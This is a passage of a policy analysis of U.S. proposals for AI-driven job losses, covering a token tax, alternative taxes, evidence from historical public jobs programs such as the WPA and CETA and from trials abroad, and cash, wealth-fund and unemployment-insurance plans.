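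But he can't have both benefits in full. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel explain why in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a nonpartisan research group. A tax that sharply reduces AI use will have little left to tax, and one that raises a lot of money probably won't slow AI much. Casar's 3% tax is the second kind. The price of AI has been falling by much more than 3% each year, so few employers would delay a layoff because of the tax. At the rates needed to fund millions of jobs, the tax would reduce AI use enough to cause a serious problem for the program's budget.

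**Competition with China.** Critics warn that AI development would move abroad. Casar replies that he doesn't want a race to the bottom in which Chinese and American workers both lose. He could also make a more practical argument. A company can avoid a tax on data centers by building them in another country, but a tax on selling AI to American customers can apply wherever the computers are. The open-weight rule is harder to defend, because an American company that paid for a domestic model would always bear the tax, while one that downloaded a free Chinese model would owe it only if it used the model to cut workforce costs.

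**Costs passed to customers.** The law would tax AI companies, but they could raise their prices to cover it. Gordon and Patel expect the cost of a token tax to spread across the economy, since businesses use AI to produce other things. Michel adds that a tax on something businesses buy can build up as goods pass from one company to the next. The amounts would be small at first. If a company spent 5% of its budget on AI and its supplier passed on the whole 3% tax, its costs would rise by 0.15%. But schools and hospitals would pay too, including some that the program was meant to help.

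A tax rate that adjusts to need can rise much higher than its sponsors first expect. Casar's model for an adjustable tax is the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone service with a fee that regulators reset every quarter to raise the amount they need. The fee rose from below 10% of the phone revenue it covers in the early 2000s to above 30% in recent years, mainly because that revenue shrank. Phone companies usually add the fee to customers' bills. AI revenue is growing, so a tax on it wouldn't have to rise for the same reason.

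AI companies could game a tax on tokens because they define their own tokens. Wamhoff and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different counts on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that Congress would be taxing a measurement the companies control. In May 2026, Casar wanted to measure tokens and computing power together. By August, his bill instead taxed the value of tokens or sales revenue, whichever was higher, which he told The New York Times would stop companies from gaming the system by redefining a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

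The objection is weak against this bill, though it would be strong against a flat charge per token. If a company made its tokens twice as large and charged twice as much for each, their total value and the tax would stay the same. Tax authorities would have more trouble valuing tokens that nobody buys, such as those a company uses in its own research.

### What economists would tax instead

Economic theory gives some support to critics of a tax on AI. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under ideal conditions, a government should tax what people consume and not what businesses use to produce it. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* relies on this result and adds that a tax on capital that can easily move ends up reducing wages. The conditions are strict, though, and governments can't usually compensate everyone who loses from a new technology. Arnaud Costinot and Iván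 Werning of MIT studied that more realistic case and found that the best tax on robots was between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Robots aren't the same as AI services, but this result suggests that a tax at Casar's starting rates would do little harm, while much higher rates would be hard to defend on these grounds.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think the timing of tax reforms matters most. Brookings' *Future tax policy* summarizes their view that some make sense now, while others would be counterproductive until AI is far more autonomous. A tax whose rate rises with unemployment fits that advice only roughly, because unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities.

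Gordon and Patel would instead tax income from capital, including profits, dividends and gains from rising share prices. They cite work by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner on the federal debt, which official forecasters expect to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. In every scenario the three economists studied, AI slowed the rise but didn't stop it. The debt grew least when workers lost their jobs to AI and the gains went to the rich. In that scenario, taxing the gains at ordinary income rates would bring the debt below today's level.

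This approach is closer to the party's "Tax the rich" than to Casar's bill. It would also tax people who grew rich from AI without running an AI company, such as the shareholders of a bank that replaced its clerks. Casar objects that profits may have nothing to do with AI, so the revenue wouldn't rise reliably with job losses. Michel and the Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* also oppose higher taxes on capital. The institute prefers cuts to income and payroll taxes, with matching spending cuts. Lower payroll taxes would narrow the tax gap between workers and machines that Casar criticizes, but this plan would leave no money for a jobs program.

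Other members of Congress want to tax AI infrastructure. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as housing and public lands, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Ron Wyden, also of Oregon, wants to tax the receipts of data center operators, with help for displaced workers as a priority. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would also fund worker assistance from AI infrastructure. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), expressly avoids a tax on AI use.

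Federal revenue might also rise without a new tax. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to it by 2030 under existing law, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). Michel mentions an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in one year. Much of that would go on chips and buildings, which Casar's bill wouldn't tax, so 3% of it, or $42 billion, is a generous upper limit on what his starting rates could raise.

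| Source of money | Revenue per year | Jobs at $70,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas's electricity tax | $1.76 billion | 25,000 |
| Casar's 3% tax, Anthropic alone | $2.04 billion | 29,000 |
| 3% of $1.4 trillion in AI spending | $42 billion | 600,000 |
| Existing taxes with rapid AI growth, 2030 | Up to $216 billion | 3.1 million |
| Warren's wealth tax, 2021 estimate | $300 billion | 4.3 million |

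The job numbers are calculated as if the whole sum went to jobs, which none of the sponsors proposes. Most of the extra revenue in the Yale projection could easily go to reducing the deficit, cutting taxes or covering the rising cost of Social Security and Medicare instead. Casar's bill would raise much less, but all of its revenue would go into a trust fund for the Work Protection Administration, which would make the money harder to divert.

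## What earlier public jobs programs achieved

The United States has run two large public jobs programs, one in the 1930s and one in the 1970s. Both put hundreds of thousands of people to work within months. There is much less evidence that public jobs lead to ordinary employment afterward, and training for particular industries has done better at that. Most programs served poor or long-unemployed people, often during an economic slump, and few served workers who had permanently lost a steady professional job.

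### The Works Progress Administration

President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Works Progress Administration (WPA) in May 1935, when about one in five American workers was unemployed. The WPA did most of its work before the 1940s, although Mother Jones places it in that decade. Its employment peaked at 3,334,594 in November 1938, according to the overview *Works Progress Administration*. It closed in June 1943, when war industries were short of workers.

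The WPA hired through the relief system. Local welfare offices certified that applicants were in need, and the WPA usually accepted their certification, according to GG Archives' *The WPA Under the Federal Works Agency*. In February 1936, more than 90% of the people in the wider federal works program came from the relief rolls, according to official figures reprinted in GG Archives' *The Works Program in Review* (1936).

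Only one member of a family could hold a WPA job. Officials estimated in 1935 that 5.15 million people on relief were able to work and looking for jobs, and the family rule cut the number of planned jobs to 3.55 million. The rule kept out most married women, and women held about one in seven WPA jobs in 1938. Jobless people with savings or a working relative usually didn't qualify. Even at its peak, the WPA employed about a third of the unemployed. A program of the same size relative to today's labor force would have about 10 million jobs.

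The agency's final report, WPA (1946), puts average earnings at $54.33 a month, roughly $1,250 at 2026 prices. The government set the pay, so these weren't union jobs. For several years the WPA paid the local hourly rate for each trade and limited workers' hours, which helped protect union pay scales. In 1939 Congress required most WPA workers to put in 130 hours a month without a matching raise. Building workers went on strike in many cities, and the WPA dismissed thousands of them.

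The WPA employed about 8.5 million people over its lifetime. They built or improved 651,000 miles of road and 125,110 buildings, and installed 16,100 miles of water mains. White-collar workers ran literacy classes, recreation centers and child-health centers. The totals combine repairs with new construction, so they are a poor measure of value, but the work was plainly more than the "leaf raking" opponents complained about.

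Economists disagree more about the WPA's effect on private jobs. Relief workers' spending may lead local shops to hire, but private employers may also have to compete with the program for workers. Neumann, Fishback and Kantor (2010), in *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market*, studied American cities during the New Deal. Before the WPA, private employment rose after increases in relief spending. In the WPA years, private employment fell after such increases while private earnings rose, which suggests that employers were competing for workers. In the NBER's *The Impact of New Deal Spending and Lending During the Great Depression*, Price Fishback puts the pre-WPA gain at one private job for every eight relief cases.

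Employers had trouble hiring even though so many people were out of work. One likely reason is that a WPA job was steadier than many private ones, and a worker who left for a few weeks of private work might not get back into the program.

*How Successful Was the New Deal?* (Fishback 2016) reviews the wider research and reports that a dollar of public works or relief spending raised income in a state by about a dollar. That dollar includes the workers' own wages, so there is little sign of a further boost to private business. The spending also reduced crime and several kinds of mortality. *Effects of New Deal Spending and the downturns of the 1930s* found that relief grants had somewhat negative effects on local labor markets in 1939 and 1940, but large WPA layoffs in 1939 may explain this.

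The unemployment rate for the period depends on whether WPA workers are counted as employed. The usual historical series counts them as unemployed and gives a rate of about 19% for 1938. The economist Michael Darby counted them as employed and got about 12.5%. By either measure, the WPA relieved unemployment on a huge scale but did not end it.

### The public service jobs of the 1970s

Congress passed the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA) in 1973 and greatly expanded its jobs program the next year, during a severe recession. The federal government gave money to states, cities and counties, which hired unemployed people or passed the money to schools and nonprofits. Enrollment rose from about 300,000 in May 1977 to a peak of 755,000 in April 1978, according to *Public Service Employment* (Cook, Adams and Rawlins, 1985). At its peak, the program provided about one job for every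 eight unemployed people.

The main criticism was that local governments used the money for posts they would have funded anyway, which economists call substitution. Suppose a city gets a federal grant for 100 jobs and uses it to pay 40 clerks it already employs and 60 new hires. Its workforce grows by only 60, and it can use the 40 salaries it saves to avoid a tax increase. If each of the 100 jobs cost $70,000, roughly the cost today of a job paying $25 an hour, the grant would cost about $117,000 per added job.

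The crudest way for cities to replace their own spending with federal money was to lay off workers and rehire them with federal funds. In *Countercyclical Job Creation Programs of the Post-World War II Era*, written for Congress, Levine (2003) notes that lawmakers tightened the rules because they thought this was widespread.

Substitution is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a city would have done without the grant. Suppose the same city was short of money and about to cut its staff from 1,000 to 900, but the grant let it keep all 1,000. The grant saved 100 jobs even though the workforce didn't grow. A researcher who assumed the city would have kept 1,000 employees anyway would wrongly conclude that the grant saved no jobs.

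Estimates from the time vary enormously.

| Who made the estimate | Method | Share of jobs lost to substitution |
|---|---|---|
| George Johnson and James Tomola, 1977 | National employment statistics | 0% after three months, 58% after a year, 100% after 18 months |
| Michael Wiseman, 1976 | The same data with other assumptions | 0% to 80% after a year |
| Cook and colleagues | Local researchers judging jobs in about 40 areas | 18% in July 1977, 11% in December 1980 |

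Cook and colleagues had the best information, because their researchers knew the local budgets and interviewed officials, but they also had to rely on judgment. In July 1977, 31% of the jobs counted as created only because a researcher thought the local government would otherwise have cut them. If none of those jobs had been at risk, substitution would have been 49%, not 18%. Ellwood and Welty, in *Public Service Employment and Mandatory Work*, conclude from a review of American programs that a carefully run program can keep substitution near 25%, while a badly run one can be wasteful and counterproductive. At 25% substitution, a program that spends $70,000 per funded job would spend about $93,000 for each job it adds.

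Substitution also depended on the type of employer. In December 1979 the rate was 20% in the city and county governments that ran the program, 14% in school districts and 7% in nonprofits. This is a problem for the Working Families Party's plank, because the employers that already have union contracts are more often governments and school districts than nonprofits.

Congress reduced substitution by making the jobs less useful to local governments. It reserved more places for poor and long-unemployed people in 1976 and 1978, and in 1978 it also tightened pay limits and generally capped each worker's time in the program at 18 months. Police and fire departments lost interest, and more of the jobs went to nonprofits. By December 1980, average pay in the areas studied was only 19% to 27% above the minimum wage.

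Public-employee unions supported the pay limits because they feared cities would replace their members with federally funded workers. The law also required equal pay for similar work, so cities that couldn't afford the regular rate under the limit invented lower-paid titles such as "aide" and "trainee."

President Reagan ended the CETA public service jobs program in 1981. Nonprofits protested, but local officials said little because the program no longer helped them much. *Implementation of the Phaseout of CETA Public Service Jobs*, a report by federal auditors at GAO, found that slightly more than half of the former workers without a job were receiving public assistance. Their benefits averaged about $300 a month, less than half their former pay.

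### Guarantees in India and Argentina

India passed a law in 2005 that promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. The promise was legally binding, but local officials could meet it only if they had the money and staff to open worksites. Puja Dutta and colleagues at the World Bank found that 45% of rural households wanted work under the scheme in 2009–10 and only 25% got any.

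The best evidence on the scheme's wider effects comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state government to randomly choose which areas would first get a more reliable way of paying workers. Poor households' earnings rose by 14% in those areas, and 86% of the gain came from work outside the scheme, because private wages and employment rose. Kasy and Lehner cite this in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025) as evidence that public jobs needn't crowd out private ones.

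The result may not carry over to the United States. The experiment compared a better-run version of the scheme with a worse-run one, and employment grew most in villages where a few landowners held much of the land. Employers with that much power can hold wages down, so a public alternative can raise pay without reducing employment. American employers have some of this power, but probably less in cities with many workplaces. In December 2025 India replaced the scheme with one that promises 125 days of work but lets the central government set each state's budget in advance. Critics say this turns a guarantee into an ordinary program with a fixed budget.

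Argentina started its program for unemployed heads of household in 2002, when a financial collapse had pushed unemployment above 20%. Participating parents got 150 pesos a month, then about $50, generally for at least 20 hours of work or training a week. About two million people had joined within a year. The government soon closed registration, so the program was an emergency measure rather than a lasting right to a job.

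Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion found that Argentina's Jefes y Jefas program reduced unemployment and extreme poverty. But it drew in as many people who would otherwise not have looked for work as people who would have been unemployed. An American job guarantee could do the same, in which case a cost estimate based only on the number of unemployed people would be too low.

### The Austrian trial

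The closest test of a job guarantee in a rich country took place in Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Participants first trained for up to about eight weeks. Some then took subsidized jobs with private employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents.

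Collective agreements between Austrian unions and employers set the minimum pay, so the jobs were much closer to the party's idea of a union job than the WPA's were. The pay was low, however, with a minimum of about €1,500 a month in 2020, compared with an average wage of €3,308 in the town.

Kasy and Lehner helped design the trial and used three comparisons:

- They paired the first 62 participants by age, sex, education, health and work history. One person in each pair, chosen at random, started four months before the other. In February 2021 the researchers compared the two groups.
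- They compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns, to see whether the program harmed residents who weren't eligible.
- They compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three of those other towns, which allowed them to follow the effects for longer.

| Outcome | With the program | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days employed, early and late starters | 53% | 6% |
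| Monthly income, early and late starters | €1,280 | €888 |
| Index of the benefits of work (0 to 1), early and late starters | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Days employed over three and a half years, compared with other towns | 771 | 216 |
| Of those, days in ordinary jobs without a subsidy | 198 | 169 |

The index covers freedom from financial strain and the things people get from work besides pay, such as a structured day, contact with others and a recognized place in society. Early starters felt more active and more respected, and worried less about money. There was no clear effect on anxiety, depression or physical health.

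The program provided jobs but moved few people into the regular labor market. Participants worked 555 more days than people in the other towns, and 518 of those days were in subsidized jobs. Kasy and Lehner report a 17% rise in unsubsidized employment, but that is only 29 days in three and a half years. They reply that the goal was to end long-term unemployment in the town, not to increase ordinary employment. Long-term unemployment did fall below 1% of the working-age population, a larger drop than in any of the 25 comparison towns.

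The study found no sign that the program took jobs from other residents or that people searched less for work while waiting to qualify. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point relative to similar towns. That result could be chance, because the same method showed a bigger fall in roughly three in ten of the comparison towns, which had no program.

The employment service spent €1,092 a month per person, 28% more than the €850 it spent in the other towns. The difference was small because most of the €850 was unemployment benefits, which Austria can keep paying for years. American benefits usually end after 26 weeks or less, so the same program would save much less on benefits in the United States.

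The trial was also small. The income comparison covers only 38 people, and only about a third of the people contacted in the other towns answered the surveys. Participants were about 45 years old on average and had spent more than four of the previous ten years unemployed. Kasy and Lehner argue on the Pitchfork Economics podcast page *The many benefits of a guaranteed job program* that such a program could work in the United States. It might well help people there with similar histories, but a programmer laid off last month is in a very different position.

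### Public jobs, training and job-search help

Most evaluations measure whether people have an ordinary job after a program ends, and public employment does poorly on that measure. Kasy and Lehner summarize the research as finding that job-search help and training for particular industries are somewhat effective, while public employment isn't. In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 studies from around the world and found that the benefits of training grew over two or three years, but public jobs had little effect on later employment and sometimes reduced it. People in public jobs have less time to look for other work, and they may not learn anything that private employers want.

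Job-search help can change who gets a vacancy without adding any jobs. In a large experiment with young jobseekers in France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that those who got help gained partly at the expense of those who didn't. A public jobs program does add jobs, unless they replace ones that would have existed anyway.

American trials of subsidized jobs are more encouraging for some groups. Danielle Cummings and Dan Bloom reviewed recent trials in 2020 and found some lasting gains in employment, especially among the most disadvantaged. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality's *More Lessons Learned From 50 Years of Subsidized Employment Programs* (2023) argues more broadly that such programs are cost-effective and easy to expand. It describes an experiment from the 1980s in which seven states trained welfare recipients as home health aides and then employed them for up to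 a year. Their earnings rose in most of the states and stayed higher after the subsidized jobs ended.

That experiment is a good precedent for the healthcare jobs that Julie Gonzales mentioned at the party's launch. But the participants had been earning very little, so even an aide's wage was an improvement, which it wouldn't be for most office workers. The Georgetown center also acknowledges that programs have neglected older workers and researchers have rarely studied them, so there is little evidence about what would help a 55-year-old clerk.

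The best evidence on placing people in good jobs comes from sector-based training. These programs work with employers in a field such as healthcare or information technology, select applicants likely to succeed, teach them the skills for a specific job and help them find one. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials in 2022 and found that the programs raised earnings by between a little over 10% and more than a third. The gains came largely from moving people into better-paid occupations, not just from getting more of them into work.

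Those results would probably be smaller in a national program. The programs in the trials were small, turned away many applicants and depended on employers who were hiring. Several trained people for entry-level computer support, which is now exposed to AI. A new program would have to decide again which occupations to train people for, and it might choose wrongly.

Apprenticeship has a good reputation, but the evidence for it in the United States is weaker. A 2012 study of ten states by the research firm Mathematica estimated that people who completed a registered apprenticeship would earn about $240,000 more over their careers than similar people who never started one. But the study didn't assign people to apprenticeships at random, and many apprentices don't finish. Those who do are probably more capable or determined than average, so the apprenticeship itself may account for only part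 of the gain.

### Programs for displaced workers

Fear of automation has led to federal programs before. In 1962 Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, partly to retrain workers whose skills new machines had made obsolete. Enrollment in the program's classroom training rose from 32,000 in fiscal 1963 to 177,500 in fiscal 1966. After President Johnson declared a war on poverty in 1964, the program's focus moved from displaced workers to the poor.

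The closest American precedent for giving public jobs to laid-off professionals is the Public Employment Program of 1971, which employed about 185,000 people at its peak. The aerospace and defense industries had been cutting staff, and the law gave preference to displaced scientists and engineers, but also to veterans, young and older workers, migrants, welfare recipients and several other groups. Cook and colleagues remark that targeting so broad "amounts to none at all." Excluding teaching, no more than a third of the jobs could be professional, and the federal government would pay at most $12,000 a year toward a salary, according to Levine. The program therefore offers little evidence on whether public jobs help professionals recover.

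Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. The program paid for training and extended unemployment benefits, but it didn't provide public jobs. A group of workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade was an important cause of the layoffs. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022.

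Evaluations of the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance program disagree. Mathematica reported in 2012 that participants earned less over the next four years than similar laid-off workers who weren't in the program, partly because many were in training instead of working. Benjamin Hyman later studied workers whose approval depended partly on luck, because some federal investigators approved more petitions than others. He found that workers whose petitions were approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those whose petitions were denied, though their yearly advantage had faded by the end of that period.

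Hyman's method is stronger because it compares people who differed mainly in which investigator they got. His result gives some hope that retraining can help workers whose old jobs aren't coming back. But trade was easier to establish as a cause of job losses than AI would be, because investigators could check import figures and ask customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers.

### How much applies to AI

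The best-supported lesson is that governments can create jobs quickly if they have the money. The WPA and related programs employed more than 3.8 million people within a year of starting, and the 1970s program added about 450,000 workers in 11 months. WPA officials thought a lack of advance planning had made much of the early confusion and waste inevitable. They advised governments to keep projects ready, pay the usual wage for the work and stop making people prove they were poor to get a job.

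A program for laid-off professionals would probably have different strengths and weaknesses. Local governments in the 1970s preferred skilled workers because they could put them to work immediately. But they were also most likely to have hired these workers without the program, and many of the workers could have found other jobs. Congress never found a rule that avoided both problems. Limiting a new program to people who had been out of work for several months would reduce the waste, but it would leave them idle for those months.

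War production absorbed the WPA's workers, and Congress designed most of the 1970s public jobs to be temporary, so neither program tested what to do when a kind of work disappears for good. For that problem, the evidence is more encouraging for training than for temporary public work.

Defenders of public jobs reply that critics judge the programs by the wrong standard. Rose, in *Historicizing Government Work Programs*, separates "workfare," which requires people to work for their welfare benefits, from "fair work," which gives jobs to people whom society normally expects to be employed. She counts the WPA and the 1970s jobs as fair work. On this view, a public job is worth having for its wage and for what the worker produces, whether or not it leads to a private job. Cook and colleagues point to the libraries that WPA workers built and to LaGuardia Airport in New York, which millions of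 people still use.

This is a good reply for permanent jobs like those Greg Casar's bill would favor. If a childcare center needs staff and the worker stays for ten years, it hardly matters whether she would have done well elsewhere. The reply is much weaker for a job that ends after three years, as in the New Jersey pilot, because the worker then has to find another employer.

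## Other answers to AI job loss: cash, shares, insurance and retraining

Many of the plans that American politicians put forward in 2026 to deal with AI job losses would send people money, give the public shares in AI companies, extend unemployment benefits or subsidize training, but wouldn't create any jobs. Better unemployment insurance would work well alongside a jobs program like the Working Families Party's, because people need an income while they wait for a job. The cash and ownership plans compete with it more directly, since they would take money from many of the same companies to pay people whether or not they worked.

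### Shares in AI companies

On 6 April 2026, two weeks before the party launched its platform, OpenAI published a 13-page paper on how governments should prepare the economy for advanced AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), the company proposed direct payments to citizens and a safety net that would expand automatically. The payments would come from a national investment fund that owned shares in AI companies and other businesses. AI companies would provide some of the starting money, and every citizen would have a stake in the fund, including people who still had jobs.

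The paper doesn't commit anyone to paying for the fund. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", as quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *[OpenAI] Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. In August the company awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop the ideas, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would also have to be very large to make much difference. If it paid out 5% of its value each year, it would need about $6.8 trillion to give $1,000 a year to each of roughly 340 million Americans.

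Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill on 18 June that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies as a one-time tax. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that the shares are worth $7 trillion. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, starting 90 days after the bill became law. Smaller companies would owe it once they reached that threshold.

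The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, sets its tax so that the Treasury ends up with half of a company's shares. A company with 100 shares could issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. No one would need cash to pay the tax, which matters for a business like Anthropic that is losing money. A company such as Google, which has large businesses besides AI, would first have to split in two so that the public got half of only the AI part.

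The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. Sanders also mentions healthcare, education and housing, but payments of that size would use up nearly all the money. A customer service representative who lost a $43,000 job would get back about 2% of her pay. The same $350 billion would fund five million public jobs at $70,000 each.

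Sanders's office is only partly right when it says that AI companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The Treasury couldn't lose money it had put in, because it would have paid nothing for its shares. But the public would own half of the companies, so its stake would lose value too. If the companies' value fell by 40%, the annual payment would drop to about $600.

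The fund might also struggle to produce the cash, because fast-growing technology companies usually pay small dividends or none. It would probably have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in a decade, and the public would lose much of the control that Sanders wants it to have. According to the bill's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a commission of seven people would vote the shares, with worker welfare and public safety among its goals. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) objects to the government having the power to block corporate decisions. If the commission used that power to slow down AI and protect jobs, it would probably also shrink the payments.

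The threshold is another problem because a company with $199 million in AI sales would lose half its stock by selling $1 million more. Its owners might hold back growth or move the business abroad, although the bill has rules against that. The companies would also go to court, where they could argue that the levy is a direct tax on property and not an excise tax, as the bill calls it. The same objection could defeat a wealth tax. The bill had no cosponsors by late September, but interest in public stakes extends beyond the left. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that members of the Trump administration were already discussing milder versions.

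### A dividend that waits for job losses

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress, announced an "AI dividend" on 20 April, the day before the Guarantee launched. Payments would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to the policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Bores compared the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

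The comparison explains why someone might want the law in place early, but job displacement is harder to identify than a burned-down house. Congress would have to decide what counts as meaningful displacement and how to measure it, and neither the unemployment rate nor counts of AI layoffs would answer those questions.

Descriptions of the plan also differ on who would be paid. *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement* says the money would go to people whose jobs AI replaced, while Bores's memo refers more broadly to giving Americans a direct stake in the wealth AI creates. Bores would raise at least some of the money from a tax on AI use, much like the one in Greg Casar's jobs bill. If such a tax raised $41 billion a year, each person would get about $6,000 if 6.8 million displaced workers shared it, or about $120 if all Americans did.

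### Longer and larger unemployment benefits

On 23 October, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft bill to strengthen unemployment insurance. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) lists Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as cosponsors.

States run most of the current unemployment insurance system and set their own benefits. The U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly benefit would be at least 75% of the worker's average weekly pay in her highest-paid recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

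A customer service representative in Ohio with steady pay of $43,000 a year earns $827 a week. Ohio's unemployment insurance replaces half of that, or about $413. Wyden's bill would raise the benefit to $620, which adds up to about $5,400 more over 26 weeks. A programmer earning $133,000 would get a smaller share of her pay because weekly benefits are capped. In a state with an average wage of $1,300 a week, the cap could be as low as $867, about a third of her former pay.

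*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill under which unemployment benefits would last up to 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5%. Since the mid-1980s, the rate has been that high only after the 2008 financial crisis and during the 2020 pandemic. An advantage of this trigger is that nobody has to prove AI caused the unemployment. But AI could eliminate much of the work in several occupations while the overall rate stayed well below 8.5%, and people in those occupations would find it just as hard to get similar jobs.

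For them, the more useful part of the bill is Transition Wages, a program that would support people while they retrained. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support, but also cites a Roll Call report of income support for up to two years. Because the program is for people displaced by AI or other technology, applicants would presumably have to show why they lost their jobs.

Unemployment insurance is also poorly suited to new graduates, the group with the clearest evidence of harm, because a graduate whom nobody has hired has no earnings to insure. In recent years fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have received regular benefits. Monroe (2026), in *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, considers how AI disruption could affect the rest. Wyden proposes a separate jobseeker's allowance for people the main system misses, such as gig workers. Whether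 it would help many new graduates depends on its eligibility rules.

Employers pay for regular unemployment benefits through state payroll taxes, so more generous benefits would eventually make workers more expensive to employ. That would add to the tax advantage Casar says AI already has. Wyden wants the federal government to pay the full cost of the extra weeks of benefits in bad times, and his proposed data center tax would fund help for workers.

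The Trump administration wants to make unemployment benefits harder to keep. In November the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) proposed requiring at least five job-search activities a week. That might push some people back to work sooner, but it can't help much when few employers in their field are hiring. Wyden is in line to lead the Finance Committee once Democrats take control of the Senate in January. That improves his bill's chances there, though Trump could still veto it.

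### Training, service jobs and better data

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) found that many of the bills in Congress centered on training. The broadest bill discussed here is the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced on 24 September. It would set up a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

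Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies would supply the money, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Congress would initially lend the fund $30 billion. Kelly's office didn't immediately answer when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise each year. The profits tax would collect nothing from an AI company that was losing money, and if the other two taxes also raised little, the fund would start in debt with little to spend.

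The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of pay for 26 weeks, much as Wyden's would. It would also fund paid service positions leading to careers that depend on human judgment or physical presence, which makes it the closest of these proposals to a jobs program. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that the service jobs would give experience to entry-level workers whom AI is squeezing out. Kelly's plan could help the young people whom insurance doesn't cover, if the grants paid for enough places. The American Federation of Teachers supports both this bill and Casar's, so at least one large union doesn't see them as alternatives.

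Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed a tax credit for employers that train workers in AI. The credit would reduce federal tax revenue, and employers could claim it without waiting for unemployment to rise. It should appeal to Republicans because it requires no new tax or agency. But employers could claim it for training they would have provided anyway, and laid-off workers would have no employer to claim it for them.

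The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which also has support from both parties, is mainly meant to improve government data on how AI is changing employment. Better data wouldn't give workers any income, but every plan triggered by AI job losses needs a way to detect them. Getting employers to cooperate may be hard if reporting is voluntary, because the companies cutting the most jobs would have the least reason to take part. The American Action Forum, a center-right research group, describes a Senate bill (S. 4476) that would let companies decline to report without penalty.

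### Work or income

Casar wrote in The American Prospect that most Americans want "the opportunity to work hard at jobs worth doing". The Austrian job trial gives his view of work some support, as does the Blue Rose poll in which far more people chose new jobs than direct payments. Casar also doubts that training helps much when there are too few jobs.

Supporters of cash answer that a payment lets people decide what they need. Bores's memo mentions learning new skills, caring for family and starting something new. A displaced programmer might rather take six months of income while she looks for another software job than join a conservation crew. Cash is also faster. In 2020 the Treasury sent its first pandemic payments about two weeks after Congress passed the law, while even the WPA needed months to hire people. Officials who must quickly find work for thousands of people will also probably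 invent some tasks of little value.

Regular cash payments modestly reduced how much people worked in an experiment that Eva Vivalt and colleagues ran and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to fund. They gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who got $50 a month. Many people worry that government payments would lead recipients to stop working, but Sanders's dividend would be only a twelfth as large as the payments in the experiment, and its more serious problem is that nobody could live on it.

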